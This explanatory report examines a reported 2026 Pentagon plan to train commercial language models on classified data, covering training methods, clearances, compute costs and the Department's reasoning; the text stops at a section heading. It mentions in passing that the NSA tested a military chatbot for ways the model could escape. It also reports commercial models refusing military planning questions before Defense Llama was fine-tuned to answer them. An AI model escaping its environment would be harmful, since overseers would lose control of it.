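# The Pentagon's Plan to Let AI Companies Train Models on Classified Data

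## What was reported in March 2026, and what it would change

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text. US intelligence agencies and the US military have had such models on secret computer networks since 2024. As far as the public record shows, the commercial models on those networks could read a secret document that a user gave them but did not learn from it. On 17 March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans for secure facilities where companies such as OpenAI and xAI, the maker of Grok, would train military versions of their models on classified data. "The Pentagon" here means the Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

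The story came from one unnamed US defense official, who spoke on background. The official said that training on classified data should make models more accurate and effective at certain tasks. The Department would still own the data, though in rare cases company employees with the right security clearances might see some of it. The Pentagon would first test how well models perform after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Two other people, familiar with how such operations work, said the training would take place in a data center approved for classified projects, where a copy of a company's model would be paired with the classified data. Their account is based on how this kind of work usually goes, so it does not independently confirm that the Department plans to do it. The Department did not comment before publication.

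So the evidence that the plan exists comes from one person, and the wording matters because "discussing plans" could describe an agency that has a site and a budget or one that has only held a few meetings. Other outlets used firmer wording. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* said the Pentagon was "making plans", and The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* kept "discussing" only in the body of the article. Engadget also said the Pentagon would train the models, whereas MIT Technology Review said the companies would. Engadget inferred from OpenAI's and xAI's recent agreements with the Department that both would probably take part. That is a reasonable guess, but it is Engadget's own, since MIT Technology Review had named the two as examples of companies that build language models.

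Cameron Stanley, who heads the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), spoke on the record that day in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). His office buys AI and spreads it across the Department. Stanley discussed how the military would replace the models of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, after a dispute over limits on their use, and said the Department was pursuing several language models at once. Only an unnamed official said that those models might be trained on classified data.

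### Reading a report and learning from it

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. The largest of the first Llama 3 models, which Meta released for public download in 2024, had 70 billion. Training sets these weights. A training program gives the model a stretch of text and hides the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct token more probable, and moves on to the next stretch of text. After enough repetitions, the weights hold grammar, facts and ways of responding, all mixed together.

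Inference means running a trained model to get an answer, which leaves its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning is a second, smaller round of training that changes an existing model's weights using new data. The March report concerned this kind of further training, since each company would bring a copy of a model it had already built.

Suppose an analyst who covers Iraq asks an AI model how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf, and the answer is in a secret report written last night. Agencies now handle such questions by retrieval, which German (2026) illustrates with a similar case in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*. Software searches a library that contains only documents this analyst may see, finds the report, and adds its text to the model's input alongside the question. The model uses both to write an answer. These systems often erase the question and answer when the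 session ends, and the model itself is unchanged. If an analyst who covers China asks the same model the same question, the software searches a different library, and the answer draws nothing from the report.

Now suppose that the company had trained the model on the report, along with many thousands of others. The analyst types the same question. No search takes place, and no document sits in the input. If the model gives the right number, it does so because training moved the weights towards that number. In symbols, with W for the weights as the company delivered them and W′ for the weights after training on the report, the two cases are:

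- Reading: P(answer | question and report; W)
- Learning: P(answer | question; W′)

P is the probability that the model gives a particular answer, and the bar means "given". In the first line, the report is an input that whoever runs the system can leave out. In the second, all that remains of the report is a slight change spread over billions of numbers in the model, and everyone who uses the model uses those numbers.

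The example overstates how well training teaches a single fact. A model that saw the report once among thousands might not reproduce the ship count, or might give a wrong one with no sign of doubt, and learning next week's count would take another round of training. Models more reliably learn the vocabulary and recurring patterns of a large body of reports. The two methods can also be combined, because a model trained on secret reports can still look up last night's report before it answers.

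### Clearances, compartments and approved buildings

Executive Order 13526, which governs most classified information in the United States, sets three levels according to the harm that officials can reasonably expect from disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. A person needs a clearance at the right level to see classified information.

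People with a clearance must also need the information for their work, a rule called need to know. Agencies also divide their most sensitive material, such as reports that could expose a particular spy or a particular method of intercepting messages, into compartments, and approve people for each one separately. Two analysts with the same Top Secret clearance may therefore have no right to open each other's files. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the data company Unstructured, told German that an Iraq analyst, for example, has "no business reading reports from covert assets on Chinese military technology".

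Retrieval suits this system because users are checked before the model receives any documents. In training, the model takes in the documents before any user can be checked. That is why Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that a single model shared across the Department could pass information to people not cleared for it.

Buildings and computer systems also need approval. An accredited facility is one the government has formally approved to hold classified work up to a stated level. Amazon Web Services' *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025*, for instance, describes a planned group of data centers for work up to Secret. The Pentagon rates cloud systems on its own scale, where Impact Level 6 covers information up to Secret and Impact Level 7 covers information above it. Accreditation determines where data may be stored,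 but not which people with access to the site may read which files. A model trained inside such a facility is therefore protected by the limits on where data may be stored, but not by the limits on who may read each file.

### What the military and the intelligence agencies had already done

Some of what the official described has been routine for years. The table compares the proposal with earlier systems, and the third column matters most.

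| System | Who trained it | What it learned from | What it does with classified material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven's image models (from 2017) | Contractors | Military drone and satellite footage | Labels objects in images |
| GPT-4 for intelligence agencies (2024) | OpenAI | Its ordinary training data | Reads it |
| Defense Llama (2024) | Scale AI, starting from Meta's Llama 3 | Military doctrine, law of war, policy | Reads it |
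| Claude Gov (2025) | Anthropic | Undisclosed; shaped by agencies' feedback | Reads it |
| o3 at Los Alamos (2025) | OpenAI | Its ordinary training data, as far as is known | Reads it |
| The March 2026 proposal | AI companies, on their own models | Classified data, such as surveillance reports | Reads it and learns from it |

Companies have long trained AI on material that the military collected for itself. In 2017, the Pentagon began Project Maven to have software search drone video that its analysts had no time to watch. People drew boxes around vehicles and buildings in thousands of frames, and contractors trained computer vision models to draw the same boxes. These models return only a box and a label such as "truck", so a user can't question them about a village in the footage. Language models produce sentences, which is how most secrets are written down, so they could repeat classified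 details from their training data.

Language models reached the most secret networks in 2024. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that Microsoft had spent 18 months placing a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in a cloud with no connection to the internet, for US intelligence agencies. About 10,000 people could in theory use it, once the agencies had tested and accredited it. The model was static, so it could read files but not learn from them, whereas the plan now under discussion would train models on classified data. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, described this as a safeguard that kept the model "clean", because a model that learned from its users' questions might somehow reveal that information later.

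Later models did learn something new for their government users. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils 'Defense Llama' large language model for national security users* (2024) describes in detail how the data company Scale AI made Defense Llama, which it showed a reporter in November 2024. When officers on classified networks asked ordinary models about war planning, the models declined or recommended diplomacy. To fix this, Scale AI fine-tuned Llama 3 on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy, using pairs of questions and good answers. It then corrected the model's tone using people's ratings of its replies and the intelligence agencies' style guides. In the demonstration, Defense Llama discussed which munition to use against a hardened building near a civilian site, a question that a commercial model shown beside it refused. The government publishes much of its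 doctrine, law and policy. On this account, the model learned how military staff talk and what it may discuss, and it encountered classified information only when someone supplied it.

It is less clear whether Claude Gov, which Anthropic announced in June 2025, was trained on classified data. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, Anthropic promised fewer refusals over classified material, a better understanding of intelligence and defense documents, and more skill in the languages that matter to the agencies. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the product who said it could run in top secret environments. Anthropic credited customer feedback for the improvements and did not describe the training data. Feedback can be a list of complaints, which a company can act on without holding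 classified documents. MIT Technology Review counted Claude Gov among the models adapted for government work, not as a case of training on classified data.

By early 2026 this kind of use was heavy, and all of it was inference. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude in the war with Iran through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that carries on the older project's name. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) describes how intelligence analysts increasingly give language models raw intercepts and reports to sort. *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (Axios, 2026) reported that Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems that February, though German's wording, "among the only," is safer given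 Defense Llama.

### How new the step would be

The official's plan is new in a fairly narrow sense. A company that builds general-purpose language models would train its own model on classified data, changing the model's weights. The Decoder, following MIT Technology Review, called the official's remarks the first known indication that this could happen. The word "known" matters because several pieces of evidence come close to showing an earlier case.

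The closest example comes from the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, which belong to the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* describes Chandler, a prototype language model that the Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore laboratories trained together in 2025 without pooling their data. Each laboratory trained a copy on its own files and shared only the weights. Software averaged the copies into one model and returned it for the next round. According to Sandia National Laboratories (2026), the team started from Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion weights, and Sandia first contributed about 150 million tokens, compared with about 2 billion tokens of public research papers used to check the method. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the responsible federal office, said that the office would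 need a lasting ability to train and retrain models "with our classified datasets".

That is the same ambition, stated openly three months earlier, but the project differs somewhat from the Pentagon's plan. In its article, Sandia calls the data sensitive but never says that the prototype learned from anything classified. The laboratories also did the work themselves on a model that anyone can download, so Meta had no part in it and didn't see the files.

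Los Alamos has a commercial model too. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived under armed guard with the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases. Venado, the supercomputer that runs the model, then moved to a classified network. Vox adds that the records of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests are "now training data for artificial intelligence". If o3 was trained on those records, another department had already taken the step reported in March 2026. But Vox does not name o3 in that sentence, which could refer to the many specialized models a weapons laboratory trains itself. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) mentioned only running OpenAI's model on Venado.

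*Building a Specialized GPT*, an AFCEA opinion column by Brandon Stackpole, who manages a secure communications program in the US Army, makes a bolder claim. It describes, in the present tense, models that learn first from unclassified military text, then from "vast, curated libraries of classified data" on an isolated system, and finally from the corrections of cleared analysts. This may be happening somewhere, but the column names no program, agency or model that has gone through the process, and Stackpole's job is connecting classified networks, not training models. The column explains the idea clearly but is weak evidence that anyone has carried it out.

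Amazon has announced up to $50 billion of new computing for government customers, including in its Secret and Top Secret regions, with construction to begin in 2026. The services it listed include software for training and customizing models, which a customer with clearance and data could use on classified material. It is unclear from the announcement whether any customer has done so.

The companies' contracts with the Pentagon come closest to the proposal itself, but the important text is missing. A lawsuit by the news site The Intercept forced the release of the agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that all four provide for "iterative refinement" of the companies' models and let the companies receive briefings on military missions and sets of test questions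 drawn from the Department's work. Test questions are used to measure a model, and a company could also train on them, but the published language does not provide for that.

OpenAI's later paperwork goes a little further, with a heading for the testing, evaluation and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models", which one version defines as models designed for national security use. Both OpenAI and the Pentagon disown that version as a draft because of a clause in it about refusals. The amendment of 27 February 2026, which opened classified networks to OpenAI's models, keeps the heading, but the government has blacked out everything beneath it, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). So OpenAI's contract already had a section for military versions of its models 18 days before the MIT Technology Review story. The redacted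 text may provide for training on classified data, or only for what Scale AI did with doctrine and style guides.

Since March, public news has mostly been about which models run on which networks. On 1 May the Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The companies included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of the move away from Anthropic's models on classified systems was complete. Installing a model on a classified network lets it read classified data but does not by itself put that data into the model's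 weights.

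## How training in an accredited data center would work

To install a model on a classified network, a company delivers its weights and the Department runs them. Training the model there also requires a large body of prepared secret data, people with permission to handle it, and somewhere to keep the new weights. The official and the two people familiar with such operations described parts of that procedure in March, and nothing else about it is public. Everything else in the table is inference from how companies usually train models and how agencies usually handle secrets.

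| Step | Who owns it and who may touch it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A trial on unclassified data | Company engineers could do it without clearances | Trial: the official. Staffing: inference |
| A copy of the model enters an accredited data center | The company owns the weights; cleared staff bring them in | Building and copy: the two people. The rest: inference |
| Staff pair the copy with classified data | The Department owns the data; cleared company employees see it only in rare cases | Ownership and access: the official. Pairing: the two people |
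| Training changes the copy's weights | Cleared staff of the Department, the company or a contractor run the program | Training: the official. Staffing: inference |
| Testers question the new model | The Department holds the test questions and the right answers | Inference |
| The Department opens the model to cleared users | Users see answers, but not the weights or the training files | Inference |
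| The new weights stay inside | The Department controls access; nobody has reported who would own them | Inference |

### The trial on unclassified data

The official gave commercial satellite images as an example of data for this first stage. They are a sensible choice because they resemble some of what military analysts work with, many current language models accept images as well as text, and engineers without clearances can look at the results.

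In a simple version of the test, analysts might label the types of aircraft shown in several thousand images of airfields and set a fifth of the images aside. The company trains a copy of its model on the rest. Testers then show the held-back images to both the trained copy and the original. If the original identifies 60 percent of the aircraft and the trained copy 80 percent, training has raised accuracy on that task by 20 percentage points. These figures are invented, and the Department has not said which tasks it would use or how large a gain would justify going ahead.

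Even a large gain in the trial would only partly carry over to classified work, because secret images may come from different sensors and written intelligence reports are a different kind of material. Testers would also learn little about leaks if they scored only accuracy, since nobody is harmed when a model repeats the contents of a picture anyone can buy.

### Bringing the model and the data together

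For the most sensitive intelligence, an accredited site usually means a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes SCIFs as sealed rooms where agencies store and analyze classified intelligence. The March report did not specify the level of accreditation the Pentagon has in mind. Its example of the training data, surveillance reports, can be classified Secret or higher.

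Preparing a data center to train models on classified data would presumably be at least as hard as setting up ChatGPT Mil, the Department's version of OpenAI's chatbot for sensitive but unclassified work. According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), staff had to find the computing power, keep track of the users and the security conditions attached to each, compile the data the model would use, and anticipate what people would ask. While the Defense Information Systems Agency built the environment, the National Security Agency (NSA) looked for ways that attackers could break in or the model could escape. A former defense official who had taken part in such tests called the process "arduous".

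Moving the model into the data center is the easy part. Software usually stores each weight in two bytes, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. OpenAI delivered its model to Los Alamos in briefcases.

Taking anything out is harder, because someone must first check it for secrets. A reviewer can't search a model's 70 billion weights for the ones that encode a ship's position, the way they could find and black out a paragraph in a report. Executive Order 13526 also extends classification to new material that restates classified information or generates it "in new form". No agency has publicly ruled on whether that covers a model's weights. On a cautious reading, it does, and the trained copy is classified at the same level as the most secret file in its training data. That is the main reason to expect the new weights to stay inside the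 data center, although the March report did not cover this point.

An AI company needs a facility clearance, which the government grants after examining its ownership and foreign ties. To work in the data center, each employee also needs a background investigation, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. With few exceptions, only US citizens qualify, and many researchers at American AI companies are not US citizens, so the engineer who best understands why a training run is failing may not be allowed into the building.

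Much of the work can go ahead without company staff seeing any classified data. Engineers can write the training program outside the data center and test it on harmless text in the same format. Cleared government staff can then run it inside and report a few numbers, such as how well the model predicts the next token. When those numbers look wrong, somebody has to open the files, since the cause may be garbled scans or the same report copied 10,000 times. Cleared company employees would probably get their rare access in cases like these, but the official gave no examples.

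OpenAI already has people who could do this. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks, promises cleared engineers working alongside the government and cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The Intercept found in the February contract amendment that those engineers may work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. Their stated job is to help government employees install and use the system. Preparing training data is a different job, and a clearance granted for one does not establish a need to know for the other.

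### Four things that "training" could mean

The official spoke only of training. Engineers use that word for several procedures, which need different data and different amounts of human work.

In continued pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in raw reports, just as it did with other text in its original training. The reports don't need labels, so this method suits large archives, and it is the most likely way for a model to pick up the vocabulary and patterns of intelligence reporting. Engineers usually mix in ordinary text because a model that trains only on reports tends to get worse at other tasks.

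Supervised fine-tuning, which Scale AI used for Defense Llama, trains a model on pairs of questions and good answers so that it learns to produce similar answers. An analyst might pair a set of intercepts with the summary a senior colleague would have wanted. The method mostly requires analysts' time. If each pair takes 15 minutes to write, 50,000 pairs take 12,500 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person. Agencies could save much of that time by reusing finished reports together with the raw material behind them.

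In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Classified archives could be used for the scoring. For example, the model might estimate from old satellite images whether a missile site was active, and a program could compare its answer with what agencies later established. This method needs tasks whose answers someone can check, but many intelligence questions never get a definite answer.

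An adapter can be used with any of these methods. It limits which numbers training may change. A language model consists largely of grids of weights, called matrices. Take one with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which holds 67,108,864 weights. Full training may change all of them. With the most common kind of adapter, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the original matrix W stays fixed and training fills in two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

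W′ = W + BA

At rank 16, B is an 8,192 × 16 matrix and A is a 16 × 8,192 matrix. Together they have 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 weights, about 0.4 percent of the number in the full matrix. Adding such pairs to all the main matrices of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 produces an adapter with about 207 million weights, which takes up roughly 400 megabytes.

A small adapter can hold fewer new facts than the full set of weights. But the company's original weights stay unchanged, and everything learned from the classified files sits in one small file that staff can remove. The Department could also train separate adapters for separate groups of users.

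### How much computing it takes

For each token in the training data, every weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight. This gives the usual estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Suppose the Department had 10 billion tokens of reports, which is about 7.5 billion English words, or 15 million pages. Training a model with 70 billion weights on them would take 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰ = 4.2 × 10²¹ operations. A modern AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 1,000 of them would finish in 10,500 seconds, or just under three hours. The table shows results from the same formula for other jobs on a model of that size.

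| Training data | Tokens | Operations | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 64 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 question-and-answer pairs | 50 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 53 seconds | 14 minutes |
| As much text as Sandia first contributed to Chandler | 150 million | 6.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.6 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 15 million pages of reports | 10 billion | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 2.9 hours | 1.9 days |
| As much text as Meta used to build Llama 3 | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 182 days | 7.8 years |

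Training would start from a company's finished model because building one from nothing takes 1,500 times as much computing as training the existing model on the 15 million pages (last row).

These figures are lower bounds, because chips fail and engineers usually run a job several times with different settings before they keep a result. Reinforcement learning takes more computation than the formula gives because the model must also write the answers it learns from. The leading companies do not publish the size of their models, which may well have more than 70 billion weights. On the same pages, a model that used a trillion weights for every token would take about 42 hours to train on the 1,000 chips. Even so, a few racks of chips in an existing accredited building could handle most of the jobs in the table, and none of them would require a giant new data center.

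### What today's secure systems lack

The Pentagon already has several secure places to run models, and Palantir's is the best known. MIT Technology Review noted in March that the company holds large contracts for an environment where officials can ask AI models about classified subjects without sending any of the information back to the AI companies. The military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which commanders use to combine intelligence and direct operations. Palantir's software handles the users and the data, and another company's language model supplies the answers.

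OpenAI's classified service runs only in the cloud, behind filters that the company operates and updates. According to OpenAI, the Department has also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement. Those agencies produce a good deal of the reporting that a military model trained under the March plan might learn from. OpenAI's statement covers who may use its service, but not whether the NSA's reports could become training data for a model that other parts of the Department use.

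GenAI.mil is a portal for unclassified work, open to more than 3 million military and civilian personnel. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the portal's models have clearance for Impact Level 5, the highest rating for sensitive unclassified data. According to a statement quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), data on the portal stays in the government's environment and does not train OpenAI's "public or commercial models". That wording would still allow training of a separate government model, though nobody has reported that this happens.

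All these systems only run finished models. Training requires technical access to change the weights and a company license that allows it. It also needs far more memory. Running a 70-billion-weight model takes about 140 gigabytes for the weights, while ordinary full training takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 1.1 terabytes. The program needs the extra memory to store pending adjustments and a running record of earlier ones. Adapters avoid most of this extra memory use. The chips also need very fast links because they constantly exchange results. Staff must gather the reports into one store and save copies of the half-trained model in case a run fails. Each copy may contain secrets and needs the same protection as the final model.

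Gathering the reports in one place may be the hardest part to reconcile with need-to-know rules, because the people who fix the training program may need to open any file in the store.

Cloud companies are adding accredited space where this could happen. In July, CoreWeave, which rents chips to the largest AI companies, announced that it would place its platform inside SCIFs for intelligence agencies and the Pentagon. The contractor Leidos will handle accreditation and security. Constantin observes that clearance holds such projects back more than any shortage of chips does. Konkel (2026) reports in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* that Amazon had opened a cloud for companies' own classified work a month earlier. Amazon also offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits. An AI company with the right contract might therefore be able to train in space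 it rents, without waiting for the government to build any. Neither announcement mentions the plan reported in March.

### A new model every month

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told reporters in September that the leading model changes "every month" and maybe every week, which is why the Department wants several suppliers. Vincent reports that, according to Michael, Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either. The Department aims to field new models within 30 days of their public release.

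A model that only reads classified documents is fairly easy to replace. By September, all of Palantir's Maven work had run on other companies' models for months, and the classified documents had stayed where they were. A model trained on the documents is harder to replace because what it learned is in its weights. Its successor has different weights, often in matrices of a different shape, so engineers can't simply copy the changes across. An adapter has the same limitation, since training fits its matrices B and A to one particular weight matrix W. For each new model, staff would have to bring in the weights, repeat the training and test the result.

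Three suppliers that each release a model every month would need 36 rounds of training a year. At about three hours each, those runs would take only about 105 hours on the 1,000 chips. The prepared reports and the analysts' question-and-answer pairs would carry over from one round to the next. Testing is the bottleneck. OpenAI and the Pentagon began work on ChatGPT Mil in February 2026, expected to release it in early July and did so on 31 August. A supplier could release most of a year's monthly models while one went through a process like that. Later rounds should go faster once the environment exists, as the quick change of models on Maven suggests. But a model trained on classified data needs new tests after each round, because the training can change its behavior.

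The Department could train less often, perhaps once a year. Its users would then have to choose between the newest model, which has not been trained on classified data, and an older one that has. How well the older model compared after six months would depend on how much the classified training had improved it, and nobody has published a measurement of that.

### Data centers on military land

The Army is also leasing out land for much larger data centers. In late March it provisionally chose the investment firm Carlyle to develop 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas and the data center company CyrusOne to develop 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. *以土地换算力*, 李's Chinese-language summary of Financial Times reporting, puts each project at about $2 billion. The developers pay for everything, from construction to eventual removal, and the Army receives computing power in exchange for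 the land. The Fort Bliss data center should open in the 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027, and the Dugway one two years later. The Army wants the sites to host commercial computing, process sensitive military data and have their own power supply.

More may follow. In November, the Army invited proposals for nine other bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, with 25-year leases and a deadline of 18 January 2027. According to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026), the Army will consider power plants with or without data centers, but will reject data centers without power plants. The Air Force has sought developers for bases in at least six states.

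There is little public evidence connecting these projects with the secure facilities in the March report. A lease on an Army base does not make a building an accredited facility. Each hall that holds classified data would need its own approval, and the commercial tenants would have to be kept out of it. The timing also makes a connection less likely, since training of the size estimated above could begin years before Dugway opens. These sites would matter more if the Department wanted to train very large models often or run them for millions of users.

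### What is known by December 2026

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that a company has trained a model on the Pentagon's classified data, but the Department has not publicly dropped the idea.

The "Mission Models" section of OpenAI's contract remains the best lead. In the disputed version, the task was to test, evaluate and refine such models for "national security problem sets", a phrase the document does not define. A government lawyer promised The Intercept the correct version but gave no date. OpenAI's account of the February agreement describes how its models will run on classified networks but does not mention training them on classified data. Even less information is available about Google and xAI, because The Intercept was still waiting in September for the documents on their classified agreements.

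ChatGPT Mil does not appear to be a military model in the sense of the March report, despite its name and the Department's description of it as "tailored to warfighter needs". The customization that officials described to Nextgov was for security, mainly an environment separate from the commercial service. The product handles only unclassified work. The data that staff compiled for it could be documents for the model to look up, and nothing in the officials' account suggests that the model was trained on classified data.

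The office most likely to run the program has become harder to follow. The CDAO was renamed the Super Intelligence Office after President Trump ordered agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Cameron Stanley, who still heads the office, said that its programs and partnerships would continue uninterrupted. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website now names only Stanley and one deputy, and that spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven, its best-known program. An office that withholds this information would probably not announce a training run either, so the lack of news since March is weak evidence that nothing has happened.

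## The Department's case for training on its secrets

The Department has not published an argument for training language models on classified data, but its leaders have publicly defended most of the steps that lead to such training, mainly in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. The Department of War (2026) issued this six-page memorandum on 9 January, two months before the MIT Technology Review story. In it, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force, meaning that it should redesign its work around AI instead of adding AI to existing routines.

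Combined with what the unnamed official said in March, the argument runs like this:

1. The US military has records from two decades of operations that no other military can copy.
2. Commercial AI models have not learned from those records.
3. A model that learned from them would do military work more accurately.
4. Rivals are close behind, and moving slowly is more dangerous than making some mistakes.

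If all four claims are true, the Department has good reason to train models on its secrets soon. Hegseth argued that the data is unique and that delay is dangerous, and the official made the claim about accuracy. Commercial models have almost certainly not learned from secret files, because companies train them on material they can collect, buy or generate. The main exceptions are secrets that have leaked, such as the American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published online in 2010 and 2011.

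### Data that no rival can copy

Hegseth listed five American advantages in military AI: computing power, skill at building models, entrepreneurs, capital markets, and "combat-proven operational data" from military and intelligence work. Private companies and investors supply most of the other four, so the data is the one advantage the Department controls.

He expanded on this three days later in a speech in Texas, complaining that too much of the data was "stranded" in databases built for single programs (Department of War, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*). He said legal divisions between military operations and intelligence work kept the data there, out of sight of operators, engineers and "industry who could help us exploit it". That mention of industry is the closest he came in public to the March plan, in which companies do the training.

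The official's claim about accuracy is most plausible for work where an analyst's skill comes from years of reading secret files. For example, an analyst who has followed one foreign missile brigade for 15 years might be able to tell from a photograph of its base that a launch is a few days away, because the same fuel trucks arrived before earlier launches. The Department has the earlier photographs and a record of what happened after each one, but a commercial model has been trained on neither. Similar tasks include summarizing intercepted conversations full of a unit's slang and noticing that a routine-looking report breaks a long-standing pattern. Software can look up one old photograph and show it to a model, but the analyst's judgment comes from thousands of them. Whether training would give a model that judgment has to be tested, and the official gave no figures.

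Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has given a reason why an advantage in data might last longer than one in models. At a hearing on 19 May, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), he said that America led China in AI by 6 to 12 months and that Chinese developers were copying American models cheaply by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. They can do that only with a model they can query, so a model on a closed military network would be out of their reach unless spies stole its weights, in which case China might also get some of the secrets. Michael did not draw this conclusion, but it fits the Department's argument.

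Michael also told the senators that the Chinese Communist Party can order its AI industry to build whatever it wants. The United States has to reach agreements with its companies. Michael wanted those companies to help develop "unique capabilities" in physics, aerodynamics and materials science for better weapons. Much of what the government knows about those subjects is secret, so a company might need classified data to do this well. Again, he did not say that the company's models should train on that data.

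For most of the two decades Hegseth had in mind, American forces fought insurgents who had no air force, navy or satellites, so records of those wars may teach a model little about a war with China. Since 2022, Russia and Ukraine have collected data from a large conventional war that the United States did not fight. The Department's argument is stronger for intelligence files, because American agencies watched China and Russia throughout the period.

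### The orders on data

Hegseth gave the CDAO, the Department's AI office, the power to direct the release of any Department data to "cleared users with valid purpose", within security guidelines. An office that refuses a request must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days. Michael can then settle the matter or refer it to the Deputy Secretary. In the Texas speech, Hegseth added that people who kept blocking access could lose their jobs, and their offices could lose funding.

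The military services and agencies also had 30 days to hand over catalogs of their data at every classification level. Hegseth told the under secretary for intelligence and security to handle intelligence data in parallel and to have "exploitation pathways," a term he did not define, set up by the same deadline.

Suppose the CDAO wants ten years of Navy surveillance reports for a training run. Under these rules, the Navy can't ignore the request. If it refuses, it has to persuade Michael, who also oversees the CDAO. That arrangement would make it much easier to gather the many files that training needs.

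The wording fits training less well in other ways. An engineer who prepares the reports could be a cleared user with a valid purpose, and Hegseth did not limit the category to government employees. But nobody would apply that test to the people who later question the trained model. The CDAO's power also covers only the Department's own data, not the CIA's files. At the May hearing, Michael said foreign nationals who work at American AI companies were a security concern, which helps explain why the official expected company employees to see the data only in rare cases.

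A new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive requirements that do not come from statute. The need-to-know requirement is not statutory, but it comes from a presidential order, which a board inside the Department cannot set aside.

### The seven projects

Hegseth chose seven Pace-Setting Projects to show how quickly the Department could adopt AI. Each has a single leader who reports progress every month, and the first demonstrations for users were due by 9 July 2026. The last column below is inference, because Hegseth did not say that any project needs a model trained on classified data.

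| Project | Aim | What a model trained on secrets might add |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI | Little, since the project depends on new experiments more than old files |
| Agent Network | AI agents help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack | Lessons from past plans and their results |
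| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulations of combat | Simulated enemies that behave more like real ones |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Knowledge of how foreign weapons work |
| Project Grant | Make deterrence more active, with results that planners can interpret | Patterns in how rivals reacted to earlier American moves |
| GenAI.mil | Give commercial models to three million personnel at all classification levels | Familiarity with the vocabulary of secret work |
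| Enterprise Agents | Develop a standard way to build AI agents for office work | Little, since most of the records are unclassified |

Open Arsenal is the best argument for training. It aims to get quickly from a secret report about, say, a foreign radar to a weapon that defeats the radar, and reports on such equipment build on one another over decades. Even in this case, a commercial model could read the relevant reports without having been trained on them.

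The Department was already paying for some work of this kind. According to The Intercept, four AI companies signed contracts in July 2025 worth up to $200 million each. The contracts covered prototypes for combat, automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence. The January orders gave those efforts deadlines and better access to data.

### The argument from speed

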